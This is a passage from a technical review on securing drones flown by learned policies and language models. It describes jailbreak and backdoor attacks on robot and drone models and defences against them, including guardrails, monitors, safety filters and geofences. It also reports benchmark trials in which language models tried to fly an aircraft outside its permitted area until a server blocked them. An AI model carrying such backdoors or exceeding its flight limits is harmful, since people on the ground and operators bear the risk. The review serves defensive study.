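In simulation, the RoboGuard defence cut the success rate of the RoboPAIR attack from 92.3 to 2.3 per cent. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state and the robot's map succeeded 5.2 per cent of the time. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 100 per cent to zero. The safe tasks still worked in both settings.

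The final check is mathematically sound, but only for the conditions the second model writes. Some failures occurred because that model missed a hazard, such as a hammer that somebody could use as a weapon. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. If a sign made the mapping software record a crowded roof as empty, RoboGuard would check the plan against the wrong facts. Ravichandran and colleagues did not test planted signs or fly a drone. They also note that this form of logic may not suit cases where a vehicle's motion is critical to safety, as it often is in flight.

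RoboGuard did less well in a test by another team. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails on a simulated household robot, using 300 harmful instructions and five kinds of attack. RoboGuard failed to intervene for 82 per cent of the instructions, though harmful outcomes still fell by half. The tasks differed from those in the original study, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that RoboGuard's earlier success may not carry over to unfamiliar hazards.

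| Guardrail | How it decides | Harmful outcomes | Guardrail's processing time per safe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No check | 47.7% | None |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules for each action | 35.6% | Almost none |
| RoboGuard | Rules adapted by a model, applied to the whole plan | 23.9% | 7.6 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, given only the request's text | A trained classifier | 20.1% | Under 1 s |
| MADRA | A debate among several model agents | 13.4% | 9.7 s |
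| RoboSafe | Rules written by a model, applied to each action | 5.8% | 22.8 s |

RoboSafe kept the rate of harm low, but it also blocked 91 per cent of safe instructions. The robot completed only 11 per cent of its safe tasks, compared with 65 per cent without a guardrail.

The guardrail Llama Guard missed 44 per cent of attacks when it checked the robot's plan using text alone, and 66 per cent when it also had a camera image. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household objects in the image diluted the signs of danger in the text. A guardrail for a drone may still need the image, because the text of a plan to land on a roof doesn't show whether the roof is empty or full of people.

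## What if the commands, the model or the onboard computer are tampered with?

An attacker who gets into the aircraft's own software can alter a command after the model issues it, replace the model with one that has a hidden fault, or take over the computer that runs it, all without forging a radio message or fooling a sensor. The companion computer is an especially valuable target. In one test on a real quadcopter, any program running on it could crash the aircraft.

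### Changing a command on its way to the motors

A policy writes each command into memory, and a moment later other software reads it and passes it on towards the motors. Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026), in *ASGARD*, consider an attacker who changes the command in between. The attacker exploits a memory bug to overwrite data while leaving the program code alone. If the policy's command is *a*, the aircraft receives

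*a*′ = *a* + *b*,

where *b* is an error that the attacker chooses. The policy is still working correctly on genuine sensor data, so checks on its inputs find nothing wrong.

The policy in this study sends four values: pitch for forward movement, roll for sideways movement, thrust for height, and a gain that scales the overall speed. ASGARD places a second small network, the monitor, between the policy and the motors. For every command, the monitor receives:

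1. the command as it arrived, which may be false;
2. a prediction of the state the aircraft should reach next if it follows the policy's real command;
3. a 15-number summary of the last 80 steps of the flight, which carries traces of any attack under way.

From these it estimates the command the policy intended and sends that on, without first deciding whether an attack is happening. It trained on a mixture of normal and attacked flights and learned to leave good commands alone and repair bad ones. As in ARMOR, which trains a policy to withstand false sensor data, the version that flies learned from a teacher that was given the details of each attack.

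The table shows the share of simulated missions that each controller completed and, in brackets, the share that ended in a crash. To complete a mission, the aircraft had to come within five metres of its waypoint without crashing or running out of time.

| Value altered | Ordinary policy | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18% (69%) | 25% (57%) | 95% (0%) |
| Roll | 19% (80%) | 23% (75%) | 94% (0%) |
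| Thrust | 61% (3%) | 68% (0%) | 97% (0%) |
| Gain | 64% (35%) | 85% (14%) | 94% (0%) |
| All four | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) | 67% (10%) |

When one value was altered, ASGARD completed 95 per cent of missions on average, compared with about 40 per cent for the ordinary policy and 50 per cent for ARMOR. The attack on all four values used errors of at most 1 in each, whereas the attacks on one value allowed errors of up to 4 in pitch, 5 in thrust and 15 in gain. A combined attack with errors that large would probably do more damage.

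ARMOR passes its commands straight to the motors, so it cannot repair a command that changes afterwards. Its low scores show that a correction step is useful, but not that the step has to be a neural network. Salehi and Pattabiraman did not test a simpler alternative, such as comparing the received command with a protected copy.

The monitor worked fairly well against attacks that were absent from its training. When it was trained only on pitch attacks, the aircraft completed an average of 77 per cent of missions under the other three types of attack. When it was trained only on gain attacks, the aircraft completed 96 per cent of missions under thrust attacks but 44 per cent under pitch attacks. The aircraft also completed every mission when the error in roll grew gradually, whereas with ARMOR it crashed every time.

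### How far the monitor can be trusted

ASGARD's design assumes that an attacker can't change the policy or the monitor because both are stored in read-only memory. This is plausible for a small network in the autopilot's firmware, but less plausible for one on a companion computer, which normally loads a network's weights (its trained numbers) into ordinary writable memory.

An attacker can corrupt weights in an AI chip's memory by flipping a few bits, according to *BARE-AI* (2026). The methods include lasers, electromagnetic interference and Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change. For example, if a network stores a weight of 0.5 as a standard 32-bit number, flipping just the second bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *BARE-AI* proposes a defence that looks for signs of damage in the chip's activity, finds the affected layers and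 corrects weights that are statistical outliers.

Making the weights read-only would not remove the risk, because the monitor's corrected command and its record of the last 80 steps keep changing and must be stored in writable memory. An attacker who can overwrite the policy's command may also be able to overwrite the monitor's. Salehi and Pattabiraman argue that the monitor makes the attack harder, but not impossible, by shortening the time available for tampering.

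Every command passes through the monitor, which can also make mistakes. In training without attacks, ASGARD reached the same reward as the ordinary policy, so the monitor probably rarely spoils a good command. But all the tests used one simulated quadcopter, and Salehi and Pattabiraman leave real aircraft for future work. On a real aircraft, a gust or a chipped propeller would also make the flight differ from the prediction, and the monitor might respond as if someone had altered a command.

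### Models with hidden triggers

A backdoor is a deliberately planted fault in a model that stays dormant until the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. Ordinary flight tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

In *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a network that classifies landing pads. They took more than 5,000 images from drone video, then added a small chessboard pattern and a wrong label to 30 per cent of the training images. The network then classified 96.4 per cent of clean images correctly, but only 73.3 per cent of images with the pattern.

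This is a fairly weak backdoor. The network was still correct on nearly three-quarters of the triggered images, even though the attacker had controlled almost a third of its training data. Ahmari and colleagues tested still images rather than landings. An aircraft's camera captures the pad many times during a descent, so software that combines those images might override an occasional error.

A printed trigger changes only the camera image, but many policies also use inputs that the attacker can't control. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) presents a backdoor designed for this situation, which worked better than earlier backdoors on a real wheeled robot. An attacker would face the same difficulty with a drone that combines camera images with its measured speed, but the experiment did not include one.

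An attacker may not need the training data at all. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, demonstrated two other ways in:

- **Editing a finished policy.** InfrectroRL changes a small number of weights, which takes minutes on a graphics processor. One neuron in each layer becomes a switch. The trigger turns on the first switch, and the signal passes from layer to layer until the network outputs the attacker's chosen action.
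- **Tampering with the training software.** TrojanentRL hides in the component that stores a policy's experience during training. If a developer suspects a problem and retrains the policy with the same software, the new policy gets the backdoor too.

Vyas and colleagues tested both on six Atari video games, where InfrectroRL evaded two existing defences. It is unknown how reliably a trigger would work through a drone's sensors. But an attacker could realistically reach victims by uploading an altered policy to a public repository under a name close to the original's. The researchers cite a case in which a malicious package reached users of test versions of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library.

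### Poisoning a model in flight

Some models keep learning after take-off, so an attacker can poison them without breaking into anything. *FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues) gives the example of a drone that improves its recognition of enemy tanks as it follows them. The enemy puts a mark on the tanks, and the model comes to rely on it. When the enemy removes the mark, the drone loses its target and hovers, which makes it easy to shoot down or capture.

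Investigators would then have only the copy of the model from before take-off, which is harmless. FIRA therefore sends selected parts of the changing model to the ground during the flight. After a crash, it uses them to rebuild the model and traces events from the camera to the motors. It correctly traced 95.8 per cent of 48 simulated crashes of PX4 and ArduPilot aircraft to the model. Sending 5 per cent of the model's groups of neurons was enough to detect the poisoning, which matters when the radio link is slow.

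A poisoned model caused all 48 crashes, so this accuracy figure doesn't measure how often FIRA would blame a healthy model. FIRA also helps only after the aircraft is lost. To prevent this kind of attack, a developer can switch off in-flight learning, but the model then can't adapt.

### Does the autopilot check the model it loads?

The network in PX4's mc_nn_control module is part of the firmware, so a signature on the firmware covers the network too.

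PX4's *Bootloader Secure Boot* describes how an autopilot can reject altered firmware. The manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key and puts the matching public key in the bootloader, the small program that starts the autopilot. At each start, the bootloader checks the signature. If someone has altered the firmware or signed it with a different key, the autopilot doesn't start, and the bootloader waits for a new upload.

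PX4's secure boot is optional and meant for manufacturers, who have to replace the example signing key. PX4 publishes the private half of that key with its source code, so anyone could use it to sign firmware.

RAPTOR's policy falls outside this protection because it is a separate file on the memory card. Eschmann and colleagues' instructions for the module describe no check on where the file came from. Message signing can stop an outsider from replacing the file by radio, but not someone who has the card. A feature planned for PX4 2.0 can verify separately signed parts on a memory card. PX4's description of the feature covers firmware, though a manufacturer might be able to extend it to a policy.

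ArduPilot can similarly be set up to accept only signed firmware, and its *Creating Tamperproof Firmware* explains how to install a bootloader that requires it. But ArduPilot can also run Lua scripts (small programs that add functions to the autopilot) from the memory card. Its *Security* page recommends building these scripts into the firmware so that an intruder can't replace them on the card.

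On a companion computer, the developer usually has to add a check that the model file hasn't been changed. One simple method is to calculate a hash (a short fingerprint of the whole file) after testing, and have the computer refuse to load a file with a different hash. The trusted hash must be stored where an intruder can't change it.

A hash or signature cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer tested it. Vyas and colleagues note that users of a downloaded model mainly look at how well it performs, and a backdoored model can perform well. A developer can at least retrain a RAPTOR-sized policy from scratch using software from a trusted source, but few drone developers could do the same for a large vision-language model.

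### Taking over the companion computer

Habeeb and Chen (2026), in *Ringmaster*, built a quadcopter with a commercial autopilot and a Raspberry Pi as its companion computer. They confirmed that any program on the Raspberry Pi could crash the aircraft or take control of it by sending MAVLink commands through the cable to the autopilot. A flaw in a program that streams video could therefore be enough to let an intruder do the same without compromising the flight software itself.

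A companion computer may also be exposed to other machines on its network. *ROSflight 2.0* (2025) describes a research autopilot whose companion computer sends actuator commands over a cable and can exchange ROS 2 messages with other computers over Wi-Fi. This lets a developer monitor a flight from a laptop, but without ROS 2's optional security features, another machine on the network may be able to send messages to the programs that fly the aircraft. ROSflight lets a safety pilot fly without the companion computer.

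Message signing blocks one route to the companion computer. When signing is on, PX4 doesn't forward unsigned messages, so someone without the signing key can't reach the computer through the autopilot's telemetry radio.

Developers can limit the damage from a bad program by isolating it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes containers, which give each program its own files, network connection and memory space. One system for drones also limits how much processor time a container can use, so that it can't take time the flight software needs. Containers still share the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, so an intruder who takes over the kernel can get past the isolation.

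### Keeping the flight software out of Linux's reach

Ringmaster protects critical programs even from a hostile Linux kernel. It uses hardware isolation to divide the computer between Linux and a small trusted operating system. On Habeeb and Chen's aircraft, the trusted system ran the route planner and had sole control of the lidar and the cable to the autopilot, while Linux handled the network and files.

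The planner requests data from Linux but never waits for the reply, so Linux can't freeze it by not replying. The planner's messages to the ground station pass through Linux encrypted. Linux can block them, but it can't read them or change them unnoticed.

Habeeb and Chen tested this with an obstacle that the lidar could detect only partway through the flight. When the planner ran as an ordinary Linux program, an intruder could stop it after take-off, and the drone then failed to avoid the obstacle. When it ran on the trusted side, the drone avoided the obstacle even after the researchers crashed Linux. The protection slowed data transfer by 0 to 3 per cent. The trusted operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, compared with almost 40 million in Linux, so there are far fewer places for a serious bug.

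The protected program was a conventional planner. If a vision model on Linux chose the destination, an intruder could change that destination, and the planner would avoid obstacles but fly the aircraft to the wrong place. A policy that sends rotation rates would have to run on the trusted side to be protected. RAPTOR is small enough to make this plausible, but a vision-language model that needs a graphics processor would be much harder to move there.

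Isolation also leaves the content of commands unchecked, so *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* combines it with a monitor that checks each command before it reaches the autopilot. The design separates the network software from the autopilot using seL4, an operating-system kernel whose isolation has been mathematically proven.

Without isolation, an intruder who controls the operating system could bypass the monitor, and isolation alone would not stop harmful commands in the correct format. In an earlier experiment, for example, a combination of pitch settings crashed a PX4 aircraft even though each setting was within PX4's permitted range. The researchers built the combined system for PX4 and ArduPilot in simulation.

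An easier step is to remove powers the companion computer doesn't need. ArduPilot lets manufacturers mark individual parameters as read-only, which would stop a hijacked computer from raising a speed limit or weakening a failsafe set by those parameters, but not from disarming the motors in mid-air. A developer could instead give one small program sole use of the cable to the flight controller, as Ringmaster does, and have it pass on only the commands the mission requires.

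### What a captured aircraft reveals

Someone with physical access to the aircraft can get around many of these protections. According to PX4, an exposed debug port lets someone replace all of the firmware and bypass all software security. Secure boot doesn't remove this problem, because manufacturers install its bootloader through the same kind of port. They therefore have to block access to both the port and the memory card, which holds the signing key. On ArduPilot aircraft, the card can also contain flight logs, terrain data and scripts.

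The companion computer may reveal much more. On 6 July 2026, a Russian attack drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), relaying New York Times reporting, wreckage from this and similar attacks contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers and no radio antennas. The computer's contents were not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that specified which objects to attack.

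This account comes from one side in the war, but it illustrates what a captor can learn from an unprotected computer. Terrain images may show where the aircraft was meant to fly, and the targeting code shows what it was looking for. If the captor also recovers the model, they can test it as often as they like to find inputs that mislead it. Those inputs could also mislead every other aircraft that uses the same model.

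Encrypting the storage makes this harder, but a drone usually has to start without anyone typing in a password, so the key must be on board. Storing the key in a file on the same computer offers little protection, but manufacturers can keep it in a security chip that releases it only to approved software. Operators can also leave less data to find by loading images of only the planned route.

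## Which safeguards hold when the controller is wrong?

A fixed height limit works the same way whether a bad command came from a planted instruction, a false sensor reading or an ordinary mistake. Simple limits like this have worked well in published tests, as long as the controller could not interfere with them and they received accurate data about the aircraft.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance puts a simple monitor, which engineers can check thoroughly, in charge of a complex controller that they cannot. The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while the system was running.

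Simplex has three parts:

1. **A complex controller**, such as a learned policy, flies the aircraft in normal conditions.
2. **A safe controller** does less but is simple enough to verify.
3. **A monitor** watches the aircraft and switches to the safe controller if the complex one is about to cause danger.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the monitor can also switch back once the aircraft is safe and stable. Unlike the learned controller, the safe controller doesn't have to finish the mission. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. On a delivery drone, for example, the safe controller only has to make the drone hover or land, so it can be much simpler than the software that finds the customer's garden.

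The switching rule is the hard part to design, and each system needs a new one. Switching too late may leave the safe controller without enough height or distance to recover, while switching too early makes the drone repeatedly abandon flights that would have gone well. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, that reduces unnecessary switches by passing some information from the safe controller to the complex one.

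The aviation standard ASTM F3269 applies the Simplex pattern to aircraft. The monitor hands control to a "recovery function", the equivalent of Simplex's safe controller. A formal safety assessment determines how rigorously engineers must develop the monitor.

Ramos Silva and Burke followed this pattern in DroneServer, but they note that its monitor was not developed to such an assurance level and that the server usually refuses a bad command instead of handing control to a recovery function. Refusing is enough when the aircraft is hovering and waiting for orders, but it doesn't stop an aircraft that is already flying towards danger on an earlier command.

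The betaflight-ctrl package that Sun and colleagues use is closer to Simplex, because it takes control away from the policy and makes the aircraft hover. They describe this fallback but give no measurements of how well it works.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter corrects individual commands instead of switching to another controller. Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*, which measures how much safety margin the aircraft has left. It is positive when the aircraft is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter allows a command only if

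d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant that sets how fast the aircraft may use up its margin. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. When *h* reaches zero, it may not fall at all.

Suppose a drone is flying straight at a wall, *h* is its distance in metres from a line just in front of the wall, and α is 1 per second. Since *h* shrinks at the drone's speed *v*, the condition becomes *v* ≤ *h*. The drone may fly at up to 5 metres per second when it is 5 metres from the line, but only 1 metre per second at 1 metre. If the controller commands 4 metres per second at 2 metres, the filter sends 2 metres per second instead.

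In general, the filter sends the permitted command that is closest to the requested one:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>requested</sub>‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*.

A controller that is behaving safely therefore flies the aircraft without interference.

A multicopter can't change speed instantly, so a practical filter has to allow for its momentum. *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (Misyats, Harms and colleagues, 2025) calculates the margin from the distance to each obstacle and the aircraft's speed towards it. With the paper's flight settings and a single obstacle straight ahead, the highest permitted approach speed works out at about 6.1 metres per second at a distance of 5 metres, 2.2 at 2 metres and 0.6 at 1 metre.

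This calculation requires the aircraft's velocity, the position of every nearby obstacle, and how hard the aircraft can brake. To stay within the limit when approaching at 6.1 metres per second from 5 metres away, the aircraft has to slow down at about 7.8 metres per second squared, which takes a lean of almost 40 degrees. If the aircraft can't brake that hard, it will cross the boundary even though the filter's arithmetic is correct.

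A filter that works closer to the motors needs more information. The filter in *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (Harms, Jacquet and Alexis, 2025) corrects rotation rates and thrust, so it also needs the aircraft's current tilt and an estimate of its thrust. The paper leaves limits on rotation speed for future work. The filter in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) works one level lower, correcting thrust and torque 250 times a second. It steered a quadcopter around obstacles in three real flights, but external motion-capture cameras supplied the aircraft's state.

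### Filters in real flight

Misyats and colleagues built their filter into PX4, between the velocity loop and the attitude loop. In one test, a person with a joystick tried to crash a small quadcopter in a university hallway. The filter steered it over and around obstacles and stopped it in front of a wall. In another, the quadcopter was following an ellipse at up to 2.75 metres per second when someone placed a panel in its path, and the filter steered it around the panel. Even the slower version of the calculation took about 2 milliseconds, fast enough for a position controller that runs every 10 milliseconds.

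Harms and colleagues ran their filter on a companion computer and tested it in a forest, where an operator tried to hit the trees and the ground. The quadcopter always kept the required distance from obstacles. Wind often pushed *h* below zero, but their *h* also includes allowances for speed and acceleration, so a negative value meant the aircraft had lost some of its margin, not that it had collided.

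Neither test used a learned policy, but the results are still good evidence about learned controllers, because the filter does the same calculation whoever sends the command, and a person trying to crash is a demanding test. The results apply only to controllers whose commands pass through the filter. The PX4 filter corrects acceleration setpoints, so a policy that sends tilt or rotation-rate commands would bypass it.

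In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a learned policy with a filter to fly an aircraft. The policy reads a depth image and sends PX4 tilt and thrust commands 100 times a second. The filter converts each command into an acceleration and corrects it to keep the aircraft away from the nearest visible obstacle, which takes about 0.09 milliseconds. The aircraft flew through a forest at up to 7.5 metres per second.

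The collision-avoidance guarantee that Zhang and colleagues describe for the filter applies only to a mathematical model with accurate obstacle positions. In benchmark tests, the system's success rate fell from 96.88 per cent at 3 metres per second to 56.88 per cent at 9. At higher speeds, the aircraft has less time to detect an obstacle and respond.

*FastBridge* (2026) also reports flight results separately from its mathematical guarantee, and leaves extending that guarantee to the physical aircraft for future work. Its filter works from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the surroundings. In four consecutive flights, the filter found a valid command at 4,091 of 4,092 steps. The aircraft hit nothing, and its smallest clearance was 17 centimetres.

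### The cost in performance

A filter can keep an aircraft safe without getting it to its destination. In a hallway test by Harms and colleagues, the controller commanded a quadcopter to fly forward at 1 metre per second. The filter altered that velocity to steer the aircraft around several obstacles until it reached a dead end, where it hovered.

Misyats and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they added a rule that the aircraft should fly only in directions its sensor could cover. The rule reduces the risk of hitting something unseen, but it restricts sideways acceleration, so the aircraft followed its path less accurately.

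The cost can be higher if the policy has never trained with the filter. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) compares three versions of a drone flying through a maze:

| Policy | Filter during the flight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the filter | On | Reaches the goal |
| Trained with the filter | Off | Enters a turn too fast and hits the wall |
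| Trained without the filter | On | Stops before reaching the goal |

As the second row shows, a policy trained with a filter can come to depend on it for braking, which makes the policy more dangerous if the filter later fails or somebody turns it off.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains a policy to behave as if it had a safety filter, then flies it without one. In 18 real flights around stacks of buckets, no propeller came within 3 centimetres of a bucket's rim. In a tighter layout, however, two drones touched because the policy's setpoints brought them together. This training can make a policy safer, but it leaves nothing to stop the aircraft when the policy makes a mistake.

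### Wrong information in the filter

A filter can protect the aircraft only from obstacles it has information about. Misyats and colleagues warn that an obstacle may enter the sensor's view suddenly and cause a jerky correction. Their filter is also sensitive to false readings, which are common with stereo cameras. For example, a scratched lens that produces a false reading of a nearby surface could make a filtered drone brake or swerve unnecessarily.

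*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tests what happens when drones get wrong positions from satellite navigation. In its simulation, about 65 delivery drones follow a learned policy that changes their speed to keep them at least 100 metres apart. An attacker shifts the reported positions by up to 60 metres along each axis to make drones on a collision course look safely separated.

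Zongo and Wei compared two safeguards. Both began by calculating the most dangerous traffic situation that would fit the reported positions. The first then used a barrier function to correct the policy's speed command, which made almost no difference. The second gave the policy that situation as its input and let it choose the response, which cut near mid-air collisions by 90 per cent.

One likely reason is that the first safeguard looked only one second ahead. It could hold the drone's speed or change it by about 2.6 metres per second in either direction. Over one second, that change shifts the drone's position by only about 2.6 metres, compared with the 100-metre distance it has to maintain. The policy had learned over millions of training steps to start adjusting much earlier.

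There is good reason to give a capable policy cautious inputs, but they don't protect against a faulty policy, because the policy still makes the final decision. An aircraft could combine cautious inputs with a separate filter for dangers close enough that a single correction makes a difference.

### Why a language model cannot be the brake

A geofence has to allow for the distance an aircraft travels before it stops. If the aircraft is flying at speed *v*, the safeguard takes time τ to react, and the aircraft then brakes at *a*, the stopping distance is

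*v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*).

An aircraft flying at 15 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to brake to a stop. A safeguard that reacts in half a second adds 7.5 metres, for a total of 30. If a language model has to detect the problem and command the stop, a model turn of 3.1 seconds adds 46.5 metres, for a total of 69.

The formula also gives the highest speed at which an aircraft can approach a fence and still stop in time:

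| Reaction time | Example | Stopping distance from 15 m/s | Highest safe speed 10 metres from the fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | A fast automatic monitor | 30 m | 7.8 m/s |
| 1.0 s | PX4's default Offboard timeout | 37.5 m | 6.2 m/s |
| 3.1 s | A median turn of the slowest model using DroneServer | 69 m | 2.9 m/s |

The fastest model's median turn took 0.6 seconds, which gives a stopping distance of 31.5 metres. But half of its turns took longer, and no turn has a guaranteed time limit.

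Even at low speed, an aircraft can travel too far before a slow-reacting model stops it. Ramos Silva and Burke flew an aircraft in an outdoor cage 6 metres across, with a speed limit of 2 metres per second. At that speed, a controller that took 3.1 seconds to react would need 6.6 metres to stop the aircraft, more than the width of the cage. With a half-second reaction and the same braking, it would need 1.4 metres.

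A better design enforces the fence in software that runs continuously and has a known reaction time. The warning line should then lie inside the real boundary by at least the stopping distance, plus a margin for position error and tailwind.

### DroneServer's checks

DroneServer can refuse a command before the aircraft starts to move. It checks each function call in a fixed order:

1. Has the client logged in, and may it send this kind of command?
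2. Does the aircraft's current state allow the command?
3. How dangerous is the command?
4. Has the client sent too many commands in a short time?
5. If the command needs a confirmation code, is the code valid?
6. Are the altitude, speed and coordinates within fixed limits?
7. Is the target inside the geofence?
8. Does the command meet its other preconditions?

The server also blocks a command if the checking code has an error. When the aircraft's telemetry is out of date, the server rejects commands that would start it moving but still accepts those that bring it to safety. It never limits how often a client can order an emergency landing or a return home.

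In one benchmark mission, the operator ordered the model to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, well outside the fence. The aircraft stayed inside the fence in all 110 trials of the main campaign. The models declined the order in 48 trials and tried to carry it out in the other 62, where the server blocked their commands. The models' judgement alone would therefore have been a poor safeguard.

Ramos Silva and Burke also flew this mission through MAVLinkMCP, the open-source server from which they developed DroneServer. MAVLinkMCP has no geofence, and the aircraft left the permitted area in 9 of 30 trials. The two servers differ in other ways, so the geofence may not explain the whole difference in results, but the trials confirm that some models will fly the aircraft out of the area if nothing stops them.

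The 62 blocked trials all involved much the same order, so they resemble one repeated test more than 62 different ones. The fence is two-dimensional, with a separate limit on altitude. There is also a little evidence from real aircraft. The server refused five out-of-fence commands in flight, and when a script ordered an aircraft to a point 30 metres outside the fence, the aircraft held its position and later landed normally.

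### Defects and ways around the fence

Testing showed that DroneServer's emergency stop lacked a confirmation check and that a fault in its altitude check could have hidden a geofence breach. Ramos Silva and Burke fixed both problems on 19 August 2026, eight days after the first scored trial, so some trials ran with the faulty checks.

The case for simple safeguards still holds despite these faults, because developers could find the cause in the code, correct it and test the correction. That is much harder when a language model makes a bad decision. But nobody outside the team has audited the server, and the team wrote all 29 adversarial tests that the server passed.

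The fence also applies only to commands that pass through DroneServer. A ground station or any other MAVLink program with access to the autopilot can still send the aircraft outside it. Message signing reduces this risk, but any device that holds the key can still bypass the fence.

An operator can partly close this gap by setting the same boundary in the autopilot, which applies its geofence whichever program sends the command. This works only if the learned controller can't change the autopilot's parameters. DroneServer requires its confirmation code before it changes a safety-related parameter, but a misled model can return that code.

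### Kill switches and pilot override

During the real DroneServer flights, the safety pilot could cut the motors with a kill switch that acted by radio directly on the autopilot, so it didn't depend on the model, the server or the network. Ramos Silva and Burke tried it on both GPS-guided aircraft, and it worked each time, but two successes are too few to measure the radio connection's reliability.

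A model can also request a motor cut, but that takes at least two turns because of the confirmation step. At the median speeds in the benchmark, two turns take between 1.2 and 6.2 seconds. Ramos Silva and Burke call this the weakest stop in the system and don't rely on it for safety.

Cutting the motors removes the aircraft's thrust but not its speed. A multicopter flying at 15 metres per second at a height of 20 metres takes about two seconds to fall. Ignoring air resistance, it travels another 30 metres forward and hits the ground at about 25 metres per second. Under the half-second safeguard, it would have travelled the same distance but ended up hovering undamaged.

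A kill switch is most useful in a cage, over empty ground, or when the aircraft is already out of control. If the autopilot still works, it is usually safer for the pilot to switch to a mode that brakes and hovers. The operator should set up and test that override before take-off, because some versions of PX4 don't enable stick override in Offboard mode.

### What each safeguard can still stop

| What goes wrong | Autopilot failsafes | Safety filter | Pilot with an override or kill switch |
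|---|---|---|---|
| The controller stops sending commands | Act after a timeout | Can prevent a collision but does not end the flight | Can take over |
| The controller flies towards a wall inside the fence | Usually do nothing | Stops or turns the aircraft if a sensor detects the wall | Can stop it if there is time |
| The controller flies towards the fence | Act when the aircraft reaches the boundary | Stops the aircraft if the fence is one of the filter's limits | Can stop it if there is time |
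| A policy commands a violent roll | Usually act too late | Helps only if it corrects rotation rates or motor commands | Can usually only cut the motors |
| A false GPS position drifts slowly | Usually do nothing | Can still avoid obstacles that onboard sensors measure directly | Can take over if the drone is in sight |
| A model chooses a crowded landing site | Do nothing | May keep the aircraft off people its sensors detect, but does not choose another site | Can take over |
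| An intruder controls the companion computer | Work if the intruder cannot change their settings | Fails if it runs on that computer | Works if the pilot's radio goes directly to the autopilot |
| The flight controller fails | Fail with it | Cannot control the aircraft | Works only through separate hardware |

The three safeguards cover different problems, so an aircraft with a learned controller needs more than one. Failsafes are good at detecting missing signals, and filters are good at preventing collisions, which happen too fast for a person to stop reliably. Only a person, or software that interprets the scene well, can recognise that a stable flight is going to the wrong place.

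A safeguard's effectiveness depends on where it runs as well as what it does. A filter on the companion computer can use lidar and detailed maps, but an intruder on that computer may be able to switch it off. A filter inside PX4 is harder for an intruder to reach but has less computing power, so Misyats and colleagues reduced their sensor data to 100 points before sending it to the filter.

The violent roll is the hardest case in the table because the aircraft can turn over in about a second. A fast filter could prevent this, but it would need an accurate model of the aircraft and would have to correct commands at the same level as the policy sends them. It is easier to limit the policy to velocity or position commands and accept slower or less accurate flight.

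### When the safeguard itself fails

Safeguards can fail too, because they run on the same kinds of hardware and software as the rest of the system. A learned monitor such as ASGARD can make a good command worse, and a PX4 flight mode can send the autopilot a request to defer its failsafes. An attacker may also be able to damage the failsafe directly.

*Glitch in the Sky* (Hsiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at the University of California, Irvine, that interfered with the power supply of a processor running PX4's failsafe code. A voltage drop lasting less than two microseconds can make a processor skip an instruction or read a wrong value. If that happens while the autopilot is choosing how to respond to a fault, it may choose the wrong response.

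One study tested the code for three emergencies: loss of the pilot's radio, a critically low battery, and a battery so low that the aircraft should land at once. In all three, the processor often took no action. The study also simulated 26,976 faults in the code for the third emergency, and 1,363 of them, about 5 per cent, produced a result that an attacker could exploit.

To find out what this would do to a flight, Hsiao and colleagues ran PX4 with a simulated aircraft and replaced the failsafe's chosen response with "none":

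| Emergency | Correct response | Response with the failsafe disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the pilot's radio | Return home | Hover |
| Critically low battery | Return home | Hover |
| Emergency battery level | Land | Land |

The aircraft still landed in the last case, perhaps because PX4 gives its landing logic a higher priority. This backup reduces the danger of a crash, but it could help a thief, because an aircraft that hovers instead of returning home will eventually land wherever it is.

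The attack would be difficult. The attacker would have to open the flight controller before it reached its owner, hide a small circuit board inside and work out the exact timing on an identical controller. Hsiao and colleagues tested a development board with part of the PX4 software removed, which sent their equipment a signal to time each voltage drop. A hidden device would have to find the right moment without that signal. Nobody has shown the complete attack on a flying drone.

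For most operators, a wrong setting is a more realistic threat to the failsafe, because an intruder on an unsecured MAVLink connection can change settings without opening the aircraft. Checking the failsafe settings before each flight is a simple precaution.

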